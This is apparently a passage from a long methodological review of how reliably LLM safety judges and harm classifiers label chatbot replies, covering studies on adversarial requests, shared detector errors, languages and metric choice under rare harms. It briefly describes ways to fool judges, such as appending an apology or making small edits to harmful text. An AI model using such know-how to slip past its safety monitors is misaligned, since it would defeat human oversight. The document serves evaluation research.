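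Real detectors seem to rely partly on cues like this. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which adding an apology to unsafe text could make a safety judge label it harmless, and in which small changes to replies led judges to label up to 100% of the harmful ones harmless. The experimenters were looking for changes that would fool the judges, so these results don't show how often such errors normally occur. *Judge Reliability Harness*, which describes a set of stress tests for LLM judges, used more ordinary changes. It tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all four. Changes in formatting, wording or length sometimes caused failures.

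### Accuracy near chance on 6,642 labelled replies

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels to test whether detectors stay accurate on replies to adversarial requests, which are worded to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four chatbots with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods, from asking plainly to searching automatically for wording that gets past the safeguards. People scored each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. Raters assessed whether the chatbot was complying, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired workers to label the other 4,272. They rechecked 90 of the workers' labels and agreed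 with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

In total, people rated 1,437 replies (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper mistakenly swaps the two percentages.

Schwinn and colleagues then drew a balanced subset of 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of chatbot and method. Guessing would be right half the time on this subset, and the four detectors (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) did little better. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. An accuracy of 57% on a balanced set corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.14.

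The results also varied between chatbots. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Schwinn and colleagues take such differences as a sign that a detector's accuracy on one chatbot doesn't predict its accuracy on another. But the balanced subset averages only about 137 replies per combination, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about eight points. A 13-point gap between two combinations that the researchers chose for their contrast is weak evidence by itself.

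A badly chosen threshold could also explain low accuracy. To rule this out, the researchers plotted the detector's recall against its false positive rate at every possible threshold and measured the area under the resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful reply scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the area is 0.67. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random scores give 0.5.

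For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the method used to create the requests. At 0.48, harmless replies tended to score slightly higher than harmful ones, so no threshold could have separated the two well.

### Agreement among detectors is not a substitute for human labels

A developer without human labels might run several detectors and trust the labels on which they agree. Schwinn and colleagues tested this idea with a score based on the share *p* of detectors that flag a reply:

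concordance = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

With four detectors, the agreement score is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. The researchers averaged this score over the replies to each of the 100 requests and compared it with the detectors' accuracy. On several requests, the detectors were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human raters.

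In another test, the researchers took the replies that three detectors had labelled wrongly and measured the fourth detector's accuracy on them. If the detectors' mistakes were independent, its accuracy would be the same as usual. Instead, one detector's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, another's from 59% to 30%, and another's from 51% to 23%. When detectors share this many mistakes, a majority vote removes few of them. The same risk applies to C-SafeQA, where most of Yang and colleagues' reference labels rest on agreement among language models.

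### What happens when another detector picks the replies

Schwinn and colleagues first ran another detector, StrongREJECT, on all the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. This saved effort because most replies in such tests are plain refusals. But all 5,205 harmless replies in the study are therefore ones that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged. The study leaves out the easy refusals that detectors usually label correctly, as well as any harmful replies that StrongREJECT failed to flag.

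This selection alone can produce near-chance accuracy if detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose detectors A and B each catch 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and B flags 80% of the harmless replies that A flags.

| Detector B tested on | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All replies | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| Only replies that A flagged | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

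The example assumes that detector B has the same recall on both sets. B would perform well on a random sample, but it looks about as bad as the detectors in the study.

The study therefore shows that four detectors could not sort the replies that StrongREJECT flagged. It doesn't show that they label all replies to adversarial requests at random, and it provides no evidence about ordinary conversations. Schwinn and colleagues contrast their results with the high agreement in earlier tests, but those tests used other samples, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of new replies from the effect of harder ones. A cleaner test would score the same detectors on familiar and unfamiliar replies selected by the same rule.

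Hard cases still matter when someone sends many versions of the same request and counts a success if the detector flags any reply. A detector with a specificity of 0.99 has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies, if its errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rate by the detector's precision. In one of their comparisons, the method with the highest success rate had the lowest after this correction. Their sample is suitable for estimating precision, at least for StrongREJECT, because precision depends only on flagged replies.

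Other human checks on adversarial requests have found much better agreement. For *ARES* (2026), a paper on finding and repairing weaknesses in chatbots, three security researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen exchanges. They agreed with 96% of an LLM judge's "unsafe" labels, whereas people agreed with only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags in Schwinn and colleagues' data. Both figures measure precision. Detectors don't always fail on adversarial requests, but a developer can't rely on a precision figure from another study.

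Detectors can score above chance even on a sample with many difficult replies. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes a set of 240 replies, deliberately chosen to include many that detectors disagreed about. The researchers then removed 108 ambiguous replies, which made the task easier. Of the remaining 132, GPT-4o matched the agreed human label on 103 (78%) and Llama Guard on 102 (77%).

The detectors that Schwinn and colleagues tested come from 2024 papers, and the chatbots were small and are no longer recent, but the researchers expect newer models to have the same problems. The best evidence for this is indirect. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares seven detectors, including judges built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on replies from adversarial tests. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was about 0.23, and kappa for individual pairs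 ranged from 0.03 to 0.67. Without human labels, the results can't show which detectors were wrong, but seven detectors that all matched people well would agree with each other far more than this.

### Other topics, languages and wordings

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested judges on less obvious harms. They took 89 requests from a safety test, AIRBench-2024, and added versions with different details, such as names and places. GPT-4o mini wrote most of these versions. This gave them 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini then answered all of them. A typical advice reply might give someone's credit score as probably between 700 and 750, with no warning that this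 is a guess.

Six LLM judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of the user's culture. The researchers then used Google Translate to translate the requests and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and asked the judges again. If a translation keeps everything that matters, a judge that labels the English reply safe and the Hindi one unsafe must be wrong about one of them. This method can find errors without human labels, but it misses mistakes that a judge makes in every language.

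The table shows how consistently each judge answered the safety question across the six languages. Overlap is the percentage of matching labels, and alpha is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Advice: overlap | Advice: alpha | Violence: overlap | Violence: alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | undefined | 84.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
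| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |

Alpha is higher for violence wherever it can be calculated for both topics. GPT-4o mini gave every advice reply the same label, so its perfect overlap on advice is not evidence of skill. It was also labelling its own replies. When labelling whether advice replies were refusals, Command A and Gemma 3 each had an overlap of 99.89% but an alpha of 0.00, which can happen when almost every label is the same.

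The judges also disagreed with each other, mostly about advice. On the safety of the English replies, their agreement (alpha) was 0.60 for violence and −0.04 for advice, which is slightly worse than chance. In the other languages, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 for violence and stayed just below zero for advice. The paper's French and Farsi figures for advice are identical on all six questions, probably because of a copying mistake, but the gap between violence and advice remains without them.

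Much of the disagreement about advice came from different definitions of safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges labelled most of it safe. A developer could try to settle this with a more detailed policy, but Alloula and colleagues found that judges often apply their own definition of "unsafe" anyway. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a plainer error when they read some of Gemini's labels. Gemini labelled a Hindi reply unsafe because it had no warning, but labelled the English original safe even though it had none either.

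To test the effect of wording, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write ten versions of each advice reply, with the same facts but a different tone, order, length or degree of confidence. Gemini's safety labels matched 77.9% of the time across these versions, with an alpha of 0.34, while Claude Haiku's matched 84.8% of the time, with an alpha of 0.65. Not every change of label is an error, because a confident recommendation about money may be less safe than a cautious one with the same facts.

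The study has no human labels, so it can't show that the judges are more accurate on violence than on advice, and all the replies came from one chatbot. The study still shows that a developer who has validated a judge on violent content should not assume it will handle financial advice equally well.

Studies with human labels suggest that validation carries over between some languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which tested whether chatbots would write misinformation, three LLM judges agreed with people on more than 85% of replies in most languages, including Arabic, French and Turkish, but agreement was lower and less stable in Igbo. For *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o's labels had an average kappa of 0.63 with human labels across languages, but the judge could still have done badly in individual languages.

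### A significant difference that human labels did not confirm

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. OpenAI compared one of these models, o1, with others, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one test, an automated judge scored the models' replies to 313 harmful requests, and people also checked the results. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of labels in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, estimating the automated scores from a published chart.

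| Labels | o1: safe replies | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: safe replies | Gap | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 8.6 points | 0.004 |
| People | 92% | 90% | 2 points | 0.38 |

The automated judge rated both models less safe than people did, by 11.1 points for Claude but only 4.5 for o1. Most of the apparent gap between the models therefore came from the judge. A reader who saw only the automated scores would have been confident that o1 was safer, but the human labels gave little reason to think so.

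However, the human labels don't prove that the models were equally safe. The 95% interval is about −2.5 to +6.5 points for the two-point gap and about 2.8 to 14.4 points for the automated gap, so a true gap of five points would fit both. Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's broader conclusion because it also rests on larger internal tests.

Beyer and colleagues looked for the same problem on a much larger scale. They ran ten kinds of adversarial request against 25 models and labelled about 5.27 million replies with both StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier. StrongREJECT consistently found fewer successes, as they expected from its stricter definition. But the gap between the two detectors varied by up to 25 percentage points between kinds of request and by up to 24 between models, so a developer's choice of detector could change which model looks safer. The gap differed noticeably even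 among four models derived from the same original. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which detector was wrong.

### Broad trends can survive poor agreement

Detectors can disagree about many replies and still support the same general conclusion. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot receives documents to use in its answer. Five chatbots answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the harmful answer, with documents on the same topic that did not contain it, and with unrelated documents. Three guard models labelled the 6,920 replies.

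Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66 with each other, but ShieldGemma's kappa with them was only 0.47 and 0.48. The share of replies that each one flagged depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
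| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The overall rates look fairly similar because differences between topics cancel out. A bank that chose ShieldGemma by its overall rate would miss almost all replies that help with fraud. ShieldGemma checks replies against four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and none of them is specifically about fraud.

Even so, the three guard models showed broadly the same trends across chatbots and conditions. By their majority vote, every chatbot gave harmful replies most often when a document contained the answer and least often when the documents were unrelated. Nobody checked the guard models' labels against human ones, so the models could share a bias towards flagging technical language from the documents. But a separate measure makes such a bias unlikely to be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether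 each reply gave the specific harmful information requested, and two people agreed with its judgements on 95% and 96% of 100 replies. The chatbot Qwen 2.5 7B gave that information in 15.9% of replies with no documents, 82.9% with the answer in a document and 2.3% with unrelated documents.

The size of these differences helps explain why the trends survived. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), on comparing successive versions of an AI agent, gives a formula for the error in such a comparison, which can be rearranged as

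measured gap = J × true gap + δ

Here J is the detector's Youden's J on the older version, and δ is the part of the gap caused only by a change in the detector's error rates. Suppose J is 0.6 and δ is 5 percentage points in either direction. If the true gap is 50 points, the measured gap is 25 or 35 points, and the conclusion is the same. If the true gap is 2 points, the measured gap is −3.8 or +6.2 points, so it may have the wrong sign. As with Fiedler's shared calibration, dividing by the old J also enlarges δ and can make a close comparison worse.

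The measured gap between o1 and Claude was 8.6 points, while the gap in the human labels was 2. If the human labels are right, δ must account for at least 6.6 of the 8.6 points, since J can't be more than 1. A large improvement is easier to confirm. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested a method for making models safer, and had one person, Llama Guard and Claude each label the same 100 replies. They rated 68%, 63% and 70% of the original models' replies safe, and all three rated the modified models far safer.

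Beyer and colleagues consider a similar defence of imperfect detectors. The argument is that image generation has advanced rapidly even though its standard measures are biased and often conflict with human perception, and that researchers keep refining their definitions of harm and the detectors based on them. This defence is reasonable for a field looking for big improvements, but less helpful to a developer choosing between two similar versions of a chatbot.

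### How much checking a new set of replies needs

Developers have to decide which changes, such as a new chatbot, language or topic, are large enough to require another check. If validation never carried over, detectors would be useless, because every reply is new in some way. Even checking each combination separately would take a lot of labelling. A developer with five chatbots, six languages and two topics has 60 combinations, and at 100 replies each, people would have to label 6,000 replies, almost as many as in Schwinn and colleagues' whole collection.

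Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 replies by hand when proposing a new attack, defence or model. *LLJ Cards* recommends running a trial that combines a random sample with difficult cases, reporting results separately for different groups of replies, and planning how often to repeat the evaluation. Schwinn and colleagues' study suggests also including replies that no detector has flagged. Otherwise the check can't reveal harmful replies that the detector misses, and it will make specificity look too low.

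A check of 100 replies can reveal a large drop in accuracy but will usually miss a small one. Suppose a detector had a specificity of 0.95 on the old chatbot, and the developer will investigate if the detector wrongly flags ten or more of 100 acceptable replies from the new one. This will happen 3% of the time if the specificity is still 0.95, 94% of the time if it has fallen to 0.85, and 16% of the time if it has fallen to 0.93. When about 2% of replies are inappropriate, even the drop to 0.93 is enough to make the better of two chatbots look worse. To have an 80% chance of noticing that drop, the developer would need human labels on about 820 acceptable replies from the new chatbot.

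## Which measure to trust when inappropriate replies are rare

A developer with human labels for the right replies still has to choose a measure for judging whether a detector is good enough. When inappropriate replies are rare, the same detector looks much better on some common measures than on others. The next table varies only the prevalence of inappropriate replies, keeping the detector from the running example at a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

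| Measure | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.947 |
| Accuracy of flagging nothing | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

In 1,000 replies, the detector correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 25 if half are inappropriate, but correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 49 if only 2% are. Precision and F1 fall because false flags outnumber correct ones at the lower prevalence. Accuracy rises because it depends more on the detector's specificity, which is higher than its sensitivity. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but a developer who tracked accuracy would think it had improved, and one who tracked F1 would think it had become much worse.

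### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, want a single number for choosing between judges. They think it should reflect errors on both classes and should not depend on prevalence or on which class counts as positive. Precision and F1 depend on both prevalence and the choice of positive class, and F1 also leaves out appropriate replies that the judge correctly passes. Kappa changes with prevalence too, and Collot and colleagues say its correction for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known.

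Balanced accuracy passes all three tests. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, the factor by which a judge shrinks the true gap between two chatbots. Collot and colleagues prefer it to separate figures for recall and specificity because one judge may have higher recall and another higher specificity, in which case the two figures don't settle which judge to choose.

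They illustrate this with two judges that labelled the same 1,000 replies, of which 83 broke a safety rule.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| False flags | 133 | 69 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Accuracy and F1 favour Judge B, while balanced accuracy favours Judge A, which Collot and colleagues consider the better judge.

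They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Each judge had a random recall and a random false positive rate, and labelled replies from five chatbots whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of chatbots in the right order. Choosing by balanced accuracy found that judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for F1 averaged over both classes, 68% for accuracy and 62% for ordinary F1. When only 0.5% to 5% of the labelled test replies were violations, the average loss from choosing by accuracy was more than twice as large as with balanced classes, while the loss from choosing by balanced accuracy grew only slightly.

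This is good evidence against choosing a judge by accuracy, but the simulated choices were often easy. Half of all judges drawn this way are worse than random guessing, and the true rates of two chatbots differ by 16 percentage points on average. A developer usually chooses between two decent judges, and the chatbots being compared may differ by only a percentage point or two.

### What equal weighting hides

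Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can create very different amounts of work. The next table compares three detectors, each with a balanced accuracy of 0.875, on 100,000 replies, of which 2,000 are inappropriate.

| Recall | Specificity | Hits | False flags | Precision | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1,900 | 19,600 | 9% | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% | 0.36 |
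| 0.76 | 0.99 | 1,520 | 980 | 61% | 0.67 |

The detector in the top row catches 380 more inappropriate replies than the one in the bottom row, but it also raises 18,620 more false flags for reviewers to read. Few review teams could read that many, and if the detector blocked every reply it flagged, a fifth of acceptable replies would never reach the user.

Balanced accuracy treats a percentage point of recall as equal to a percentage point of specificity. Here a point of recall is 20 replies and a point of specificity is 980. Choosing by balanced accuracy therefore gives the same result as choosing by total cost when a miss is 49 times as serious as a false flag. The general ratio is

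(1 − prevalence) / prevalence

The weight given to a miss relative to a false flag is 1 at a prevalence of 50%, 4 at 20%, 49 at 2% and 9,999 at 0.01%. The harm done by a miss does not vary with prevalence in this way. A developer may well think that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false flag, but should decide this from the consequences.

The same problem affects the choice between Judge A and Judge B. At a prevalence of 8.3%, Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B and adds 64 false flags, or four for each extra catch. If the prevalence were 2% and the error rates stayed the same, Judge A would add about 18 false flags for each extra catch, but its balanced accuracy would still be higher than Judge B's by the same margin.

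Balanced accuracy can even pick the worse judge for comparing chatbots, which is the purpose Collot and colleagues have in mind. J doesn't account for the random noise that false flags add to the measured gap. If two chatbots have similar violation rates, the number of replies needed to tell them apart is proportional to

flagged share × (1 − flagged share) / J²

In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, 200 of 1,000 replies are violations. One judge catches 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 acceptable replies, for a J of 0.225. The other catches 40 and wrongly flags none, for a J of 0.20. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge, which has the higher J. By the formula above, though, the second needs about a quarter fewer replies to detect the same difference between two chatbots.

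Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have more false positives, and advise developers to look at the four underlying counts as well. Balanced accuracy is a better default than accuracy for screening a long list of judges, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough to use on a rare class.

### The kappa paradox

Kappa separates the three detectors with equal balanced accuracy, but when inappropriate replies are rare, the running detector's kappa falls by about half, as its F1 does. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026), on replies to users who show signs of psychosis, reports kappa instead of F1 because kappa handles unequal classes robustly. This is true when inappropriate replies are common. If 80% of replies were inappropriate, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.

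Suppose two raters agree on 950 of 1,000 replies, or 95%. Their kappa is 0.90 if each flags 500 replies but only 0.14 if each flags 30, because two raters who flag so few would agree on 94% of replies by chance. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990, and *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* discusses it for tables with two raters and two labels. Researchers still disagree about whether a low kappa here is an artefact of the formula or a real warning.

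Researchers who consider low kappa on skewed data an artefact often report other measures. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed the AC1 coefficient, which is more stable than kappa when raters mostly agree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed towards one label. It reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50% for two labels. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), in which five language models sorted requests by type, still reports kappa for sets where nearly every item has the same label, but marks it as uninformative and relies on raw agreement.

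These substitutes work badly when inappropriate replies are rare. The next table compares the running detector with a program that flags nothing, when 2% of replies are inappropriate.

| Measure | Running detector | Program that flags nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 0.947 | 0.980 |
| PABAK | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| AC1 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0 |

With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it ranks detectors exactly as accuracy does. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and its estimate is small when nearly all labels are the same. It also ranks the useless program higher. Both measures remove the paradox because agreement on the easy cases raises the score.

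Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) take the opposite view in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 LLM judges and argue that raw agreement overstates how well the judges can tell replies apart. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chatbot replies, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and a raw agreement of 85%.

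Chance agreement alone can't explain a gap this large. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from ties, since the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. The balanced labels in MT-Bench lower chance agreement, rather than raising it as Norman and colleagues claim. They are right that raw agreement overstates a judge's performance, but their largest gaps provide little evidence about rare classes.

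A formula that links kappa to J explains what a low kappa means. If p is the prevalence and q is the share of replies that the detector flags, then

κ = J × 2p(1 − p) / (p + q − 2pq)

When the share of replies a detector flags (q) equals the share that are inappropriate (p), kappa equals J, however small p is. At a prevalence of 2%, a detector with a recall of 0.755 and a specificity of 0.995 flags 2% of replies, and its J and kappa are both 0.75. The detector in the running example has the same J but flags 6.5% of replies, so its kappa is only 0.36.

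Kappa therefore falls because a specificity that was adequate when inappropriate replies were common is too low now that they are rare, not because of rarity by itself. For a developer who plans to use the detector at that prevalence, a low kappa is a warning that many flags will be wrong. It doesn't mean that the detector has become worse at distinguishing inappropriate replies from appropriate ones, and kappas from samples with different prevalences are not comparable.

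Kappa becomes useless when a sample has almost no inappropriate replies. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which had people and a program rate summaries of court decisions, one set of ratings had 78.6% exact agreement but a kappa of −0.11, because nearly all the ratings were the same. Similarly, the safety judges' labels overlapped by 99.89% but had an alpha of 0.00. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report raw agreement beside kappa and alpha to help readers recognise such cases. But raw agreement can't show whether raters agree about inappropriate replies either, because the sample contains too few of them.

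### What 95.2% agreement meant in one study

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether rewording a harmful request changes the chatbot's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all the replies, and GPT-4o labelled 250 of them again as a check. For 95.2% of these 250 replies, the two models agreed on whether the chatbot had given useful harmful content. Their kappa was 0.67.

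One judge flagged 21 replies and the other 19. Together with the agreement figure, these totals fix the whole table:

| | GPT-4o flags | GPT-4o passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude flags | 14 | 7 |
| Claude passes | 5 | 224 |

The 21 flags in the table are assumed to be Claude's, but swapping the two judges' totals would change nothing important. The judges agreed on 14 of the 26 replies that at least one of them flagged. The kappa of 0.67 reflects this much better than the 95.2% agreement rate does, since a program that flagged nothing would have agreed with either judge on about 92% of replies. With so few flags, the kappa is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.85.

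The judges' disagreements nearly cancel, so Zhou and colleagues reasonably take the similar totals as evidence that their overall rates don't depend on one judge. But their main result, that 5% to 13% of requests drew a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one of four rewordings, depends on individual labels. In the check, one judge alone flagged 2.8% of replies and the other alone flagged 2.0%. If a single judge's lone flags fell at random, 8% to 11% of requests would get at least one across four rewordings. This doesn't refute the result, because some of these flags may be correct and a judge's errors may recur on the same requests. But even with 95.2% agreement, a finding about a rare class can contain substantial error.

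Zhou and colleagues also had one person label 185 replies, with unsafe ones deliberately overrepresented. Claude's kappa with this person was 0.86. This is higher than its kappa with GPT-4o, but the two samples contained different shares of unsafe replies, so the difference doesn't prove that Claude agrees better with a person than with GPT-4o.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Developers can also set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags a tolerable share of acceptable replies, say 1%, and then compare the detectors by recall. This measure doesn't change with prevalence, and it avoids the equal weighting in balanced accuracy because every detector has the same false positive rate.

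*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, an Anthropic report by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (October 2026), describes a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Claude answers with the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

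The 78% is recall measured against labels from the stronger classifier, not from people, so it doesn't reflect misuse that both programs miss. The comparison may also understate how well self-assessment performs. Zhang and colleagues write that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and such discoveries could be counted as false positives if the other classifier missed them. The target is also broader than inappropriate replies, because a conversation can involve a harmful request that Claude refused.

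Whether a false positive rate of 1% is strict enough depends on how common inappropriate replies are. The next table uses the 78% as if it were the true recall.

| Prevalence | Hits in 100,000 | False flags in 100,000 | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1,560 | 980 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 78 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

For at least half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate can be no higher than

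prevalence × recall / (1 − prevalence)

For a detector with a recall of 0.78, this limit is 1.6% at a prevalence of 2% and about 0.008% at a prevalence of 0.01%. A developer should therefore choose the fixed rate based on the expected prevalence and the number of flags that reviewers can read.

A higher false-positive rate is acceptable if a flag only triggers another check. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of blocking them. Suppose the example detector screens 1,000 replies at a prevalence of 2%, and a second detector with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 checks the 65 that it flags. If their errors are independent, about 14 correct flags and 2 or 3 false ones remain. Precision rises from 25% to 85%, while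 recall drops from 0.80 to 0.72. Detectors often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate has practical limits too. The detector has to produce a score, because a judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to move. Two detectors can also rank differently at a 1% false positive rate than at 0.1%. And a developer has to verify the rate. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 acceptable replies, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

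### How many inappropriate replies a test needs

Every measure in this section that reveals misses depends on recall, and only inappropriate replies provide evidence about recall. The number of them needed for a 95% interval of a given width is approximately

n = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / margin²

To estimate a recall of 0.80 within five percentage points, a developer needs 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 246 inappropriate replies. Finding that many requires a random sample of about 1,230 replies if 20% of replies are inappropriate, and about 12,300 if 2% are. At 2%, a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain only about 20 inappropriate ones. If the detector catches 16 of 20, its recall could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

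An enriched sample reduces the labelling work, but the developer has to correct for its higher prevalence. If half the replies in the sample are inappropriate, the example detector's precision is 0.94 on the sample but 0.25 in use, where prevalence is 2%. Recall and specificity measured on the sample apply in use only if its inappropriate replies resemble those that users see. Replies to crude requests for bomb instructions, for example, may be much easier to recognise than subtly wrong medical advice.

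If the developer sampled known groups of replies at different rates, reweighting can correct the figures. Each labelled reply gets a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number of replies labelled in that group. For example, labelling 100 of 5,000 flagged replies and 100 of 95,000 unflagged ones gives each labelled flagged reply a weight of 50 and each labelled unflagged reply a weight of 950.

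### A check of 200 replies chosen by verdict

These weights matter a lot in the 200-reply check in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, where the judge had flagged half the replies and passed the rest. Two of the paper's authors labelled all 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with them on 93% of the replies, but 13 of its 14 errors were inappropriate replies it had passed.

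The judge's recall of 88% in this sample applies only where it flags half of all replies. For any other flagged share f, the sample implies

recall = 0.99f / [0.99f + 0.13(1 − f)]

because 99% of the flagged replies and 13% of the passed ones were unsafe. The following figures are a calculation that assumes these two percentages stay the same, and the paper does not report them.

| Share of replies flagged | Implied recall | Implied share of unsafe replies |
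| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 88% | 56% |
| 20% | 66% | 30% |
| 10% | 46% | 22% |
| 5% | 29% | 17% |

If the detector flags 5% of replies, the same 200 labels imply a recall of 29%. That estimate is uncertain, since 13 misses among 100 passed replies is compatible with a recall of roughly 20% to 40%.

The assumption may well be too pessimistic. The sample included replies from models without safety training and from safety-trained models. The judge flagged about 85% of the first group and far fewer of the second. Most of the 13 misses could have come from the models without safety training. If so, far fewer than 13% of the passed replies from a safer model would be unsafe, and the judge's recall on that model would be higher than the table suggests. The paper does not break the misses down by model, so neither 88% nor 29% is a reliable estimate for a chatbot that rarely gives unsafe replies.

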